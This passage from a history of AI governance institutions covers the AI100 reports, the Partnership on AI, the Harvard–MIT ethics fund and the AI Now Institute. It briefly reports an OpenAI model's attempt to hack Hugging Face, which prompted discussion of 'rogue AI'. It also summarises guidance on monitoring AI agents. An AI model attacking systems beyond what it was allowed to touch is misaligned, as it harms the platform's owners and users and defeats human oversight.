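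Wooldridge's panel returned to the standing questions in the report it published on 10 November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's 12 main conclusions. One is that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", while the older ethical concerns need even more attention. The panel also treats cybersecurity as a major risk, both because people can abuse AI to attack computers and because powerful AI systems might themselves cause cybersecurity harm. The panel says military AI has gone from speculation to a major force in current wars.

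So the 2026 panel moved toward the concerns of AI safety without giving up those of AI ethics. The field's mainstream had changed its judgement, which is more informative than another warning from people who had been worried since 2005. The panel included Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Russell, and Toby Walsh, who had also served on the 2021 panel. However, "emerging" could describe anything from a laboratory demonstration to a serious accident, and the conclusion gives no probability of catastrophe. A future panel could check a numerical estimate more easily.

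Comparisons with the 2016 report are less exact because Stone's panel was not answering the standing questions. Only the 2021 and 2026 reports can be compared directly, so the method has had one proper test in its first twelve years.

### A forecast that aged in ten days

In an interview with the German news service hpd, *„KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden“*, the 2026 panel member Iyad Rahwan said that the 2021 panel's report had been very positive about the potential for rapid progress but had failed to foresee the success of ChatGPT. He blamed this partly on the surprising power of scaling, which means building AI systems with more data and computing power. Researchers had expected better AI to require new ideas, but then found that larger versions of existing systems could do things the smaller ones could not.

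The 2026 panel now thinks that scaling is reaching its limits because new, high-quality data is scarce and computing is prohibitively expensive (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). It expects progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. This may prove correct, but the last panel was wrong about the same question, so the new forecast warrants caution.

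The panel seems to agree, since it warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. Much of the text came from a writing workshop in Oxford early in the year, followed by many rounds of comments. The report already listed mathematics among the fields that AI was transforming. Smith (2026), in *AIhub monthly digest*, records that on 20 November, ten days after the report was published, Levent Alpöge announced a mostly AI-generated proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The digest also includes a discussion of "rogue AI", prompted by an OpenAI model's attempt to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

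A report every five years is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do, but it can still record how expert opinion changes. In 2017, researchers involved in AI100 started the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, to provide more frequent measurements. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition, and the index is now independent of the study. More officials and journalists probably read the index than the panel reports.

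Wooldridge's panel also concluded that a few American and Chinese organisations dominate the most advanced AI development, that governments agree on little about how to manage it, and that the public has had little say. The Partnership on AI had been an attempt to address at least the last of these problems.

### The companies' partnership

Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary DeepMind announced the Partnership on 28 September 2016. Horvitz and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman were its first co-chairs. The companies said they would study and publish good practice, explain AI to the public, and give outsiders an equal part in running the organisation. They also said the Partnership did not intend to lobby governments.

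Apple joined in January 2017, when the Partnership named six board members from outside the founding companies. They included Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, the economist Jason Furman and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. In May 2017 the Partnership admitted 22 more organisations. Most were non-profits, including Human Rights Watch, UNICEF, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Leverhulme centre, and the rest were companies such as Intel and Sony. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profits.

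Companies give the Partnership money, while non-profits can join without paying, since few of them could afford a fee set for a company the size of Amazon. The Partnership treats the companies' payments as gifts for its general work, so a company can't pay for a particular report. This prevents the most direct form of corporate capture, but an organisation funded by its members may still avoid doing anything that would offend them enough to make them leave.

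Baidu became the Partnership on AI's first Chinese member in October 2018. It left in 2020, after which the Partnership had no major Chinese AI company among its members. The Partnership attributed the departure to financial pressure, although relations between the United States and China were also getting worse.

Members of the Partnership on AI endorse eight broad tenets, which include commitments to protect privacy, make AI systems understandable, and oppose uses of AI that would violate human rights. Nobody inspects members' products for compliance, and members face no penalty for ignoring a recommendation. The Partnership's staff write many of its reports after consulting members, and a report's conclusions do not bind individual members.

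This arrangement let the Partnership include both Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union. It also meant that the Partnership could influence companies only by persuading them or by making it embarrassing to ignore advice they had helped write.

### Where the Partnership was firm and where it was cautious

In April 2019 the Partnership published a report on the software used to calculate risk scores in American criminal justice. ProPublica had investigated this kind of software three years earlier, and California had passed a law to replace cash bail with such scores. The report set out ten requirements, covering accuracy, bias, the training of the people who use the scores, and public oversight. It concluded that existing tools did not meet these requirements and that officials should not use them to automate decisions to keep people in jail. This advice went against a policy that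 some reformers supported.

None of the founding companies depended on selling such scores, but Amazon, IBM and Microsoft all sold facial recognition. The Partnership's paper on facial recognition, published in February 2020, explained how the technology works and suggested questions for policymakers to ask. It did not take a position on whether police should use the technology at all.

Four months later all three companies restricted their sales. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments until there was a federal law regulating the technology. They acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, after years of criticism from civil rights groups and researchers. Discussions inside the Partnership may have helped prepare the companies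 for these decisions, but the timing suggests public pressure mattered much more.

### Access Now resigns

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. In its resignation letter, Access Now said that civil society had an increasingly small role in the Partnership, and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society groups systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that allow mass surveillance, which the Partnership was not going to campaign for.

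The demand for a ban was a policy disagreement, and the Partnership could hardly have met it when its members included both sellers and opponents of the technology. The complaint about influence was more serious because a non-profit's main reason to join was to influence the companies. A small charity has few staff, and commenting on the Partnership's drafts takes time they could spend on a campaign or a lawsuit. The charity's membership also helps the companies show that they listen to critics, whether or not they change anything.

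There is a reasonable case for staying in the Partnership, and most of the other non-profits did stay. Members could question engineers and managers who would otherwise have spoken to them only through a press office. Some effects of such conversations would be invisible, such as a company quietly dropping a bad idea. But this defence is hard to test, and an organisation that places no binding obligations on its members needs some evidence that they behave differently because of it.

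### The AI Incident Database

The Partnership launched its most widely used product, the AI Incident Database, in November 2020. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, led its development. Aviation has become safer partly because investigators record accidents and near misses, so airlines can learn from each other's mistakes. AI developers had no comparable record, and a company could repeat a failure that newspapers had reported years earlier.

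An incident in the database is an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did so. Anyone can submit a report, which is usually a news article. Editors check whether it describes a new event and group reports of the same event. A developer planning a hiring tool can search for earlier ones that went wrong. The database opened with more than 1,000 reports, many of them about the same incidents. It has entries on COMPAS and on the pedestrian killed by an Uber self-driving car in 2018.

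Its editors recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI* (2026). This 55% rise does not show how much more dangerous AI became, because more people used AI in 2025 and journalists paid more attention to its failures. The number of incidents per use would be a better measure of risk, like the airlines' count of accidents per flight, but nobody has a reliable count of how often people use AI or of the harms that never reach the news.

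The individual cases are more useful than the total. In CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used them to work out how harm comes about. They found six mechanisms:

- Three involve intent: someone designs a system to do harm, misuses a harmless one, or attacks one.
- The other three are unintentional. The system fails, the people supervising it fail, or the harm comes from the way an organisation has integrated the system into its work.

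A more accurate model would help prevent some of these problems, but it would do nothing about a system that someone built to cause harm.

The Partnership's members had no duty to report their own failures to the database it started, which has relied mostly on the press. In aviation, by contrast, airlines must report accidents and a public agency investigates them. Others still found the database useful, and a separate non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it.

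### Rules for synthetic media

The Partnership asked for more in February 2023, when it published a framework for synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered. Ten organisations supported it at the start, including OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later. The framework divides responsibility between three groups:

- Companies that build the tools should make their output traceable, for example with an invisible watermark or with metadata, information about a file's origin that is stored inside the file.
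- People who create realistic synthetic media should get consent from those they depict and tell the audience what is synthetic.
- Platforms and publishers should label synthetic media when they detect it or learn of it.

The three depend on one another. Viewers learn nothing if OpenAI adds metadata to a video but a platform deletes that metadata during upload, or if the platform looks for metadata but the toolmaker has not added any.

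Supporters also agreed to publish accounts of how they had applied the framework, which made it somewhat more demanding than the original tenets. Some of these accounts describe real changes. Meta, for example, had put a "Made with AI" label on pictures that carried certain metadata. Photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs they had only retouched, so Meta reworded the label and later moved it. This account is useful to other companies because labels do little once people stop trusting them.

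These accounts come from the companies themselves, however, and outside tests have been less favorable. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora and uploaded it to eight platforms with its identifying metadata intact. Only Google's YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look. Facebook and TikTok gave no warning, although TikTok and Facebook's owner, Meta, had both supported the framework. One video can't measure how often a platform fails, but this was an easy case because OpenAI's tool had already attached the metadata.

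Supporters had therefore adopted parts of the framework, but unevenly. The Partnership's influence on what they did is also hard to determine, because governments were preparing laws on labelling, and Adobe, Microsoft and others had already been developing the metadata standard in a separate coalition.

### The Partnership among newer organisations

By the time it published the framework, the Partnership was losing its position as the place where AI companies discussed safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on the risks of the most advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined the following year, so most of the Partnership's founders now also belong to a body with no seats for civil society. Governments created their own institutes to test models, and some of these institutes have access to models before release. DeepMind had meanwhile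 opened and closed its own ethics unit.

The Partnership, led by Rebecca Finlay, still produces guidance. In September 2025 it published a report on detecting failures in AI agents while they are working. The report recommends closer monitoring when an agent's actions have higher stakes, are harder to reverse, or involve greater access to other systems. For example, an agent that drafts an email needs less supervision than one that can send money, because a person can correct the draft before it does any harm. The advice is sensible and the problem has become urgent, but companies can still ignore the guidance, as they could in 2016.

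## The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund at Harvard and MIT

Private donors set up the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund in January 2017 to bring lawyers, social scientists and philosophers into the development of AI. It gave out about $23.3 million over five years, roughly three and a half times as much as the Future of Life Institute awarded in its 2015 round. The money came from foundations and wealthy individuals, unlike that of the Partnership on AI, which companies funded. The fund's leaders saw it as a counterweight to the industry, although the two largest donors had made their fortunes in technology.

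### The donors and how they chose

Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and a Microsoft board member, pledged $10 million to the fund, and so did the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The Knight Foundation, which grew out of a newspaper business, pledged $5 million. The Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta pledged $1 million each, for a total of $27 million, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). The donors expected others to join them, but the total did not grow. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), in *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report*, count $26 million, leaving out Pallotta's pledge.

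Martin Tisné of Luminate, an Omidyar organisation, told the evaluators that in 2016 the field "hadn't taken shape at all". Donors can't easily tell which groups in such a new field will do well. Pooling their money let them share one staff and make many small grants. The Miami Foundation, a local charity that already managed money for Knight, acted as fiscal sponsor and handled the administration.

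The donors chose Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies internet law and policy, and the MIT Media Lab, which builds experimental technology, as the fund's anchors. The two centres already ran Assembly, a joint programme for software developers. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* argued that a university base could bring together voices that an industry-led project might not. Personal connections may also have helped, since the Media Lab's director, Joichi Ito, sat on the Knight Foundation's board until 2019.

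The anchors had a lot of influence over the fund, which was also paying them. Four of its eight original principals came from the two centres. In October 2017 a steering committee with six voting members began advising on grants, and it hired Tim Hwang, who had led Google's public policy work on AI, as director. The fund wanted to decide quickly and with little formality, so Hwang and the anchors found most of the other grantees through people they knew. It held only one open competition, in 2019, when seven projects on AI and the news shared $750,000.

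The anchors received $14.5 million, or 62% of all the money awarded. Including grants to other parts of Harvard, the two universities' share was about two-thirds. Choosing grantees this way was fast, but a good group that nobody at Harvard or MIT had heard of was unlikely to get a grant. Only six of the 39 grantees were outside the United States.

### The first grants

Omidyar Network (2017) announced the first $7.6 million in July. The anchors received $5.9 million for work on criminal justice, self-driving cars, and the quality of news and information. Seven other organisations shared $1.7 million. The announcement didn't divide this sum between them, but Etulain and colleagues list what each received over the fund's whole life:

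| Organisation | Purpose of the first grant | Total received |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now, New York | Bias, data collection and health care | $662,000 |
| ITS Rio, Brazil | AI in Latin America, and a conference on inclusion | $280,021 |
| Leverhulme centre, Cambridge | Making AI decisions understandable under European data law | $252,291 |
| Access Now, Brussels | Guidance on the same law | $200,000 |
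| Data & Society, New York | The human labour behind AI systems | $200,000 |
| FAT ML | A conference on fairness, accountability and transparency | $166,714 |
| Digital Asia Hub, Hong Kong | Workshops and case studies in Asia | $100,000 |

These totals add up to $1.86 million, so the seven together received little after the first round. GovAI later received $250,000, partly for a survey of public opinion that had not appeared by 2022. The fund also gave Berkeley $400,000, but for research on fairness and explanation, which was not the main subject of Russell's centre.

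### The Moral Machine

The fund's most famous project was the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill. Iyad Rahwan's group at the Media Lab opened it in 2016, and the fund later helped pay for the research. Each visitor faced 13 dilemmas, such as whether a car should hit a barrier and kill its passengers or drive on and kill people on a crossing. The site varied the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the possible victims, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. With enough answers, the researchers could estimate how much each factor alone affected visitors' choices.

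*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) drew on 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Participants generally preferred to save people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. Other things being equal, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. The countries fell into three clusters, and the preference for the young was much weaker in the one that included Japan and Taiwan. People from countries with a weaker rule of law were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

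The visitors were volunteers, so they were not a representative sample of their countries. It is also unclear what a carmaker or a government should do with their answers. In 2017 a German government commission said that self-driving cars must not choose between victims by age, although age was one of the factors that mattered most to visitors. The Media Lab nevertheless reported that a member of the commission had called the lab's research important to drafting the rules.

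The dilemmas were also artificial. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* notes that the researchers acknowledged assuming a car that could identify everyone with complete certainty and predict exactly who would die. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) ran four experiments in which people programmed a car to save either five pedestrians or its driver. Most chose the pedestrians, but their choices also depended on how likely each side was to be hurt. Real cars have to weigh risks of injury far more often than certain deaths, for instance when deciding how much room to leave a cyclist.

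### Comparing the principles

By 2019 so many companies and governments had published AI principles that few people could keep track of them. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Berkman Klein's law clinic selected 36 prominent documents, including the Partnership on AI's tenets and the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles. They recorded which of 47 principles each document contained and grouped the principles into eight themes. *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2020, found that all 36 documents mentioned fairness, 35 mentioned privacy, and only 25 mentioned human control of technology.

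The more recent documents tended to cover all eight themes, which suggested that people were starting to agree about what belonged on such a list. Whittlestone and colleagues in Cambridge had already warned that this kind of agreement did not mean people agreed about what to do. Counting promises also can't show whether anyone keeps them, and critics of the industry were beginning to suspect that companies published principles to avoid laws.

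### The work on pretrial risk scores

The two anchor institutions worked together most closely on risk scores like COMPAS, including those that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. In a 2018 paper, Chelsea Barabas of the Media Lab, with Ito, Berkman Klein's co-founder Jonathan Zittrain and two others, argued that the debate about biased predictions had started from the wrong question. A judge can learn from a score that someone is likely to miss a hearing, but not whether a text message reminder or a lift to the courthouse would prevent it. They wanted researchers to study the causes of such failures and test ways to prevent them, and to spend less effort on making predictions slightly more accurate.

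The centres also helped to write a letter asking the Massachusetts legislature to study the tools more thoroughly before adopting them, and later reported that legislators had changed a bill accordingly. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ethics and Governance of AI at Berkman Klein* (2019) warned that the scores could easily lead to discrimination and described a database the centre was building to record where courts used them. This work suggests that the researchers were not trying to protect the software, which matters for judging the accusation that followed.

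### Ochigame's accusation

Rodrigo Ochigame worked as a graduate researcher in Ito's AI ethics group for 14 months before leaving in August 2019. That December, Ochigame argued in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, published in The Intercept, that technology companies had promoted AI ethics to avoid legal restrictions and that the Media Lab had lent them its reputation. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues later reprinted the article in their edited collection, *Economies of Virtue*.

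Ochigame distinguished three ways to treat a technology such as facial recognition. A government can leave it to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments such as tests for bias, or restrict or ban it. Companies can accept the first two because they can keep selling the product, and large companies can afford the specialists that bias tests require. Ochigame argued that most well-funded research on AI ethics supported the first two options and so helped the companies resist restrictions and bans.

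The main evidence was a dispute inside the Partnership on AI, to which the Media Lab belonged. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement about California's new bail law. "We believe there is room to impact this legislation," they wrote, although the Partnership said it was not a lobbying organisation. Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the draft treated the scores as a technical problem that better data could fix. In emails that Ochigame quotes, one colleague called the Partnership's work on criminal justice "quite alarming". The four urged Ito to leave the Partnership and spend the money on groups that opposed the scores.

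Ito agreed with much of this in private. "They water down stuff we try to say," he wrote of the Partnership to David Siegel, a hedge fund manager he also described as a potential funder. Ochigame reports that Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, said at a January 2019 meeting that the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing" despite better initial intentions. The Media Lab stayed in the Partnership. Ito and Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment.

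These emails are good evidence that Ito kept the lab in an organisation he thought was weakening its members' advice. They are weaker evidence of the Partnership's final position, because its staff revised the draft after the criticism and their April 2019 report opposed automated detention. Ochigame considered the revision a meek concession that hardly affected the largest members, since none of them sold such scores. California's voters rejected the law in 2020, so it never took effect.

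The emails also do not show that companies controlled the fund's research, and some of its grants fit Ochigame's account badly. The fund gave $500,000 to the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, which hired a lawyer and helped win bans on facial recognition in at least seven cities and towns. Ochigame said the industry wanted to avoid this kind of law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, received $235,000 and supported defendants who wanted to examine the software used as evidence against them.

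Other grants fit the argument well. The fund gave $365,000 to the Oxford Internet Institute, where Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed a way to measure whether an automated system treats groups differently. Amazon built the test into a product for its cloud computing customers. The test was useful and could reveal real discrimination, but a company could also adopt it without giving up a sale. Ochigame was right about what companies would adopt willingly, and right that the Media Lab's membership helped the Partnership look independent. But the claim that the whole field was a lobbying effort goes further than the documents show, partly because people can study fairness for their own reasons even when a company finds the results convenient.

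### Epstein's money and the end of the fund

Ito had accepted money for the Media Lab and his own investment funds from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had pleaded guilty to a child prostitution charge in Florida. Ito apologised in August 2019 without mentioning the conviction. The New Yorker then revealed that he had taken steps to keep Epstein's name out of official records, and in September he resigned from MIT, a visiting post at Harvard and the Knight Foundation's board. Epstein was not among the AI fund's named donors.

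The fund lost one of its founders because of the scandal, which also made its claim to stand for ethics look insincere. The financial effect was probably small, because the Media Lab's grants covered only 2017 and 2018, while Berkman Klein's continued for another year. Etulain and colleagues found that the two centres had not kept up their collaboration, and blamed the fund's structure and incentives. They do not discuss Epstein, so it is hard to say how much the scandal contributed.

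The fund had no endowment, and it had made nearly all its grants by the end of 2019. The last project finished in 2022, although the initiative's website, *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, still describes the work in the present tense. The Miami Foundation hired Caribou Digital to assess the results. Etulain and colleagues at the firm counted more than 250 publications, and ten of the 39 grantees linked their work to a specific change in policy or company practice. Most of this evidence came from the grantees themselves, who had reason to describe their work favourably. In a random sample of 45 academic works, a third had at least 100 citations and nearly a third had five or fewer.

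Several of the smaller projects outlasted the fund. The FAT ML workshop grew into the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, now the main annual meeting for research on those subjects. The Markup, a newsroom co-founded by Julia Angwin, who had led ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, used $750,000 from the fund to get started and had raised $25 million by the end of its grant. DigiChina, which translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, moved to Stanford with money from the Ford Foundation. A project that tests ways to reduce online harassment moved to Cornell.

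## The AI Now Institute

The AI Now Institute in New York studies the social effects of AI and campaigns for stronger rules on the companies that build it. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, founded it at New York University in November 2017. It began as a university centre with close ties to the industry, but is now a separate charity that refuses company money and sees the power of AI companies as the central problem with AI.

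### From a White House workshop to an institute

In 2016 the Obama administration held four public workshops on the future of AI. Crawford and Whittaker chaired the last one, at NYU on 7 July. The White House's science and economic policy offices organised it with the university's Information Law Institute. According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts attended a closed workshop during the day and a free public event in the evening.

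The experts discussed inequality, work, health care and ethics, looking five to ten years ahead. At San Juan, 18 months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had held a session on when human-level AI might arrive. In New York the speakers discussed questions such as who should control police body camera footage. Crawford called these "the structural issues of the present" and asked who would benefit from AI, who would decide how it worked and who would bear the risks (NYU School of Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016)). GeekWire reported a sharper exchange, in which the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney told DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman that work would go faster in the United States, where "you just get the data".

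A 25-page report followed in September. Boing Boing (2016) summarised its recommendations, which included giving marginalised people a role in overseeing AI and changing two American laws on hacking and copyright. Researchers who test a company's system from outside, for example by creating false user profiles, feared prosecution under those laws. According to the report, only a handful of large organisations could also afford to build AI systems, a minor point in 2016 that later became the institute's main argument.

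Crawford and Whittaker held a second symposium at the MIT Media Lab in July 2017 and launched the institute on 15 November. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* lists six NYU schools and the American Civil Liberties Union as partners. A Quartz article reposted on downes.ca reported that the founders hoped to hire somewhat fewer than 100 researchers. The institute's advisory board included a California Supreme Court justice, the head of a leading civil rights law organisation and Suleyman, whose company had just named AI Now a partner of its ethics unit.

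The institute divided its research into four domains:

- Rights and liberties covered the use of AI by courts, police forces and other public bodies.
- Labour and automation covered hiring, the monitoring of workers and the jobs that machines might replace.
- Bias and inclusion covered the sources of discriminatory results and the lack of diversity among the people who build AI.
- Safety and critical infrastructure covered AI in services such as hospitals, where a wrong answer can injure someone.

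"Safety" therefore meant something different here than at Berkeley, where Russell's group worked mostly on machines that did not yet exist. The domains also overlap. The chapter on bias in the *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) covers both faulty data and who works in the field, on the view that a narrow group of designers will overlook problems that affect other people.

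### Who paid at the start

The largest known founding grants came from two foundations. The MacArthur Foundation lists $1.5 million for general support over four years and three months from 2017 (*New York University*). The Civic Tech Field Guide lists another $1.5 million from Luminate, an Omidyar organisation. That grant appears twice in the guide, probably by mistake. The Ford Foundation added $250,000 for a post on AI and civil rights. Together with $662,000 from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, these grants total about $3.9 million over several years, considerably less than the Berkeley centre's founding grant.

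Technology companies gave money too. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a profile by a conservative research group, lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind among past funders but gives no amounts. It does not list Google, which employed Whittaker. The founders' employers also supported the institute indirectly by letting them combine it with their jobs. Working in the industry gave Crawford and Whittaker knowledge of it that few academics had, but readers could reasonably wonder how far they would go in criticising it.

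### A procedure for public agencies

One of the institute's most influential proposals was the algorithmic impact assessment, a procedure for a public agency to follow before it uses software to help make decisions about people. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from environmental law, which requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects and publish their findings before going ahead. The aim was to make those who build or use automated decision systems answerable for the results, a goal known as algorithmic accountability.

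The procedure has seven steps:

1. The agency publishes its definition of an automated decision system. If the definition is too narrow, some software will escape review.
2. It describes each system it uses or plans to use, including the purpose, the number and kind of people affected, and the timetable.
3. It assesses each system for errors, bias and harm to particular communities, and decides how to deal with them.
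4. It explains how outside researchers will be able to examine the system once it is running.
5. Members of the public comment on these documents, and the agency responds to their questions.
6. People can challenge a poor assessment, or a harmful use that the agency has not corrected.
7. The agency repeats the assessment at intervals for as long as it uses the system.

The first four steps must come before the agency commits itself, since officials who have signed a contract have little reason to look for faults. Reisman and colleagues also wanted the procedure to cover software that an agency used but had not bought. In 2012 the data company Palantir gave the New Orleans police its analysis software for free, so the city council had no purchase to approve and knew little about it. The mayor's office declined to renew the agreement after journalists revealed it in 2018.

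European law already required some organisations to assess the risks of processing personal data. Unlike AI Now's assessments, these cover private companies as well as public bodies, but organisations need not publish them and outside researchers have no right to check them. Reisman and colleagues considered publication and outside review essential, because an agency assessing its own software might miss a problem or prefer not to find it.

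An obvious objection is delay. Federal environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, and software can be out of date by then. The comparison is a little unfair, because a scoring program is much simpler to study than a motorway, and an agency could do most of the work during its normal purchasing process. Still, a small town's housing office might find even a short assessment difficult, and Reisman and colleagues acknowledged that outside reviewers would need money.

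Companies also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. The procedure partly addresses this objection because it takes place before an agency signs a contract. At that point, the agency can demand access to test results as a condition of buying, and can go to another supplier if the company refuses. It loses most of that bargaining power once its staff depend on the software.

### What New York City did with the idea

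In December 2017, New York City's council voted to set up a task force on automated decisions, the first of its kind in the United States. An earlier version of the law would have required agencies to publish their programs' source code. The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* urged the task force to center its recommendations on impact assessments. Whittaker became a member of the task force.

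The task force never got far enough to test the idea. City officials did not give members a full list of the systems agencies used, and some members complained publicly that they could not make useful recommendations about software they knew nothing about. Its final report, in November 2019, contained mostly general advice. AI Now published a "shadow report" the following month with more detailed proposals from researchers and civil rights groups.

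Mayor Bill de Blasio then created a post to oversee the city's algorithms, and a 2022 law required agencies to report each year on the tools they used. This amounted to part of the second step, without the public comments, outside review and right of challenge that were supposed to make disclosure effective. The failure was due more to the city's reluctance to disclose than to the procedure, but it revealed a weakness in the proposal, which depends on the cooperation of the same officials it is meant to hold to account.

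Impact assessments spread further elsewhere. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) notes that Canada's government requires a checklist version for agencies that use algorithms. Officials answer questions about a system, and a higher score brings stricter requirements. A checklist is quick and treats agencies alike, but the people who complete it are usually those who want to use the system.

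### Police records and predictive policing

Predictive policing programs use past records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. Police departments bought them partly because they hoped a computer would be more objective than an officer's hunch. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) examined where those records came from in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*. If officers had stopped people illegally, planted evidence or left crimes out of the statistics, a program would learn from the resulting records as if they were accurate.

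The effect can sustain itself. If two neighbourhoods have equal amounts of crime, but police send 20 patrols to one and 10 to the other, and each patrol records two offences a week, the weekly records will show 40 offences in the first and 20 in the second. A program that divides patrols in proportion to recorded crime will then send out 20 and 10 again, and the new records will seem to justify that split. A program that gives the neighbourhood with more recorded crime more than its proportional share will widen the gap.

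Richardson and colleagues found 13 American police forces that had used or developed such programs while under official investigation, or under a court-supervised settlement, for corrupt, racially biased or illegal policing. They compared the findings about misconduct with public information on what data the programs used and when officers had collected it. For nine of these forces, they found evidence that records from the period of misconduct could have reached the program.

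They examined three cases in detail, and the evidence differed in strength:

| Police force | Misconduct | Link to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Unlawful stops and excessive force, mostly against Black and Latino residents | Direct: the department used its arrest records to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting |
| New Orleans | Unlawful stops, arrests and force, found by the US Justice Department | Very likely: Palantir's software drew on police records, but the details were secret |
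| Maricopa County, Arizona | Racial profiling of Latino drivers | Unknown: the sheriff's office disclosed too little about its programs |

The study covered only places with well-established histories of misconduct, so it can't show how common the problem is elsewhere, an important limit that Richardson acknowledged in *Predictive policing is tainted by 'dirty data,' study finds* (2019). It also did not compare the programs' predictions with actual crime. The researchers showed that bad records could reach the programs and why that would matter, but they did not measure how much those records changed the predictions.

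Supporters of predictive policing had a better reply in a field experiment in Los Angeles, which Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler reported in 2018. Officers patrolled areas chosen by a program on some days and by a police analyst on others, with the days assigned at random. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two sets of days. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, a company that sold such programs, but the random assignment made the comparison strong.

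That result does not contradict Richardson and colleagues, because the experiment tested whether the program was more biased than the analyst, and both could have inherited the same bias from earlier policing. Drug arrests depend heavily on where officers patrol, but records of burglaries and car thefts depend on it less because victims report most of these crimes. A program limited to reported burglaries is therefore safer than Chicago's risk scores, although it can still miss crime in places where people have stopped calling the police.

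Some police departments gave up their programs soon afterwards. According to the AI Now Institute, Los Angeles said in 2019 that it would drop some of its data programs after criticism, and Richardson commented that none of this work was standardised. Chicago retired its risk scores that November. Local campaigners and official reviewers had criticised these programs for years, so the study probably strengthened an existing case.

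### From research to advocacy

The institute was already helping people fight automated decisions in court. In 2018 MacArthur gave $15,000 for a workshop on such lawsuits, which AI Now ran with the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a racial justice centre at NYU. MacArthur gave $40,000 for two more workshops in 2019. The lawyers who attended had worked on cases about welfare, employment and criminal justice. In one case, disabled people in Arkansas had lost hours of home care after the state used an algorithm to decide how much help they needed.

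Whittaker helped organise the walkout of 1 November 2018, when about 20,000 Google employees left their offices over the company's handling of sexual harassment. She had also opposed Google's work on analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. In April 2019 she told colleagues that Google had ordered her to give up her work on AI ethics and at AI Now if she wanted to stay. Google denied retaliating against the organisers. She left the company in July and later argued, in an essay that Biometric Update discussed, that technology companies' hold on AI research was restricting academic freedom.

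The institute's demands became stronger in the same period. In its 2017 report, it had asked core public agencies to stop using systems that outsiders could not audit. In December 2019 it called for a ban on using software meant to read emotions from faces in decisions about jobs, schooling or criminal justice, because the science behind such software was weak. Auditing a system that does not work at all may only make it look credible.

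In November 2021 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, brought in Whittaker and two colleagues, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, as advisers on AI. The commission enforces American competition and consumer protection law and can take technology companies to court. InfluenceWatch describes the three as members of an informal AI strategy group, which had disbanded by the spring of 2023.

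Conservative critics thought this gave private donors too much influence. InfluenceWatch cites a Daily Wire article reporting that organisations funded by Pierre Omidyar, including AI Now, had placed their people in the Biden administration's regulatory bodies. This resembles the concern about GovAI's fellows taking jobs at AI companies, though here the possible influence runs from a donor to a regulator. The appointments were public and the advisers could not vote on the commission's cases, which limits the risk. But Khan chose people who already shared her view of the industry, and an agency can benefit from advisers who question its leader's assumptions.

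### Leaving the university and refusing company money

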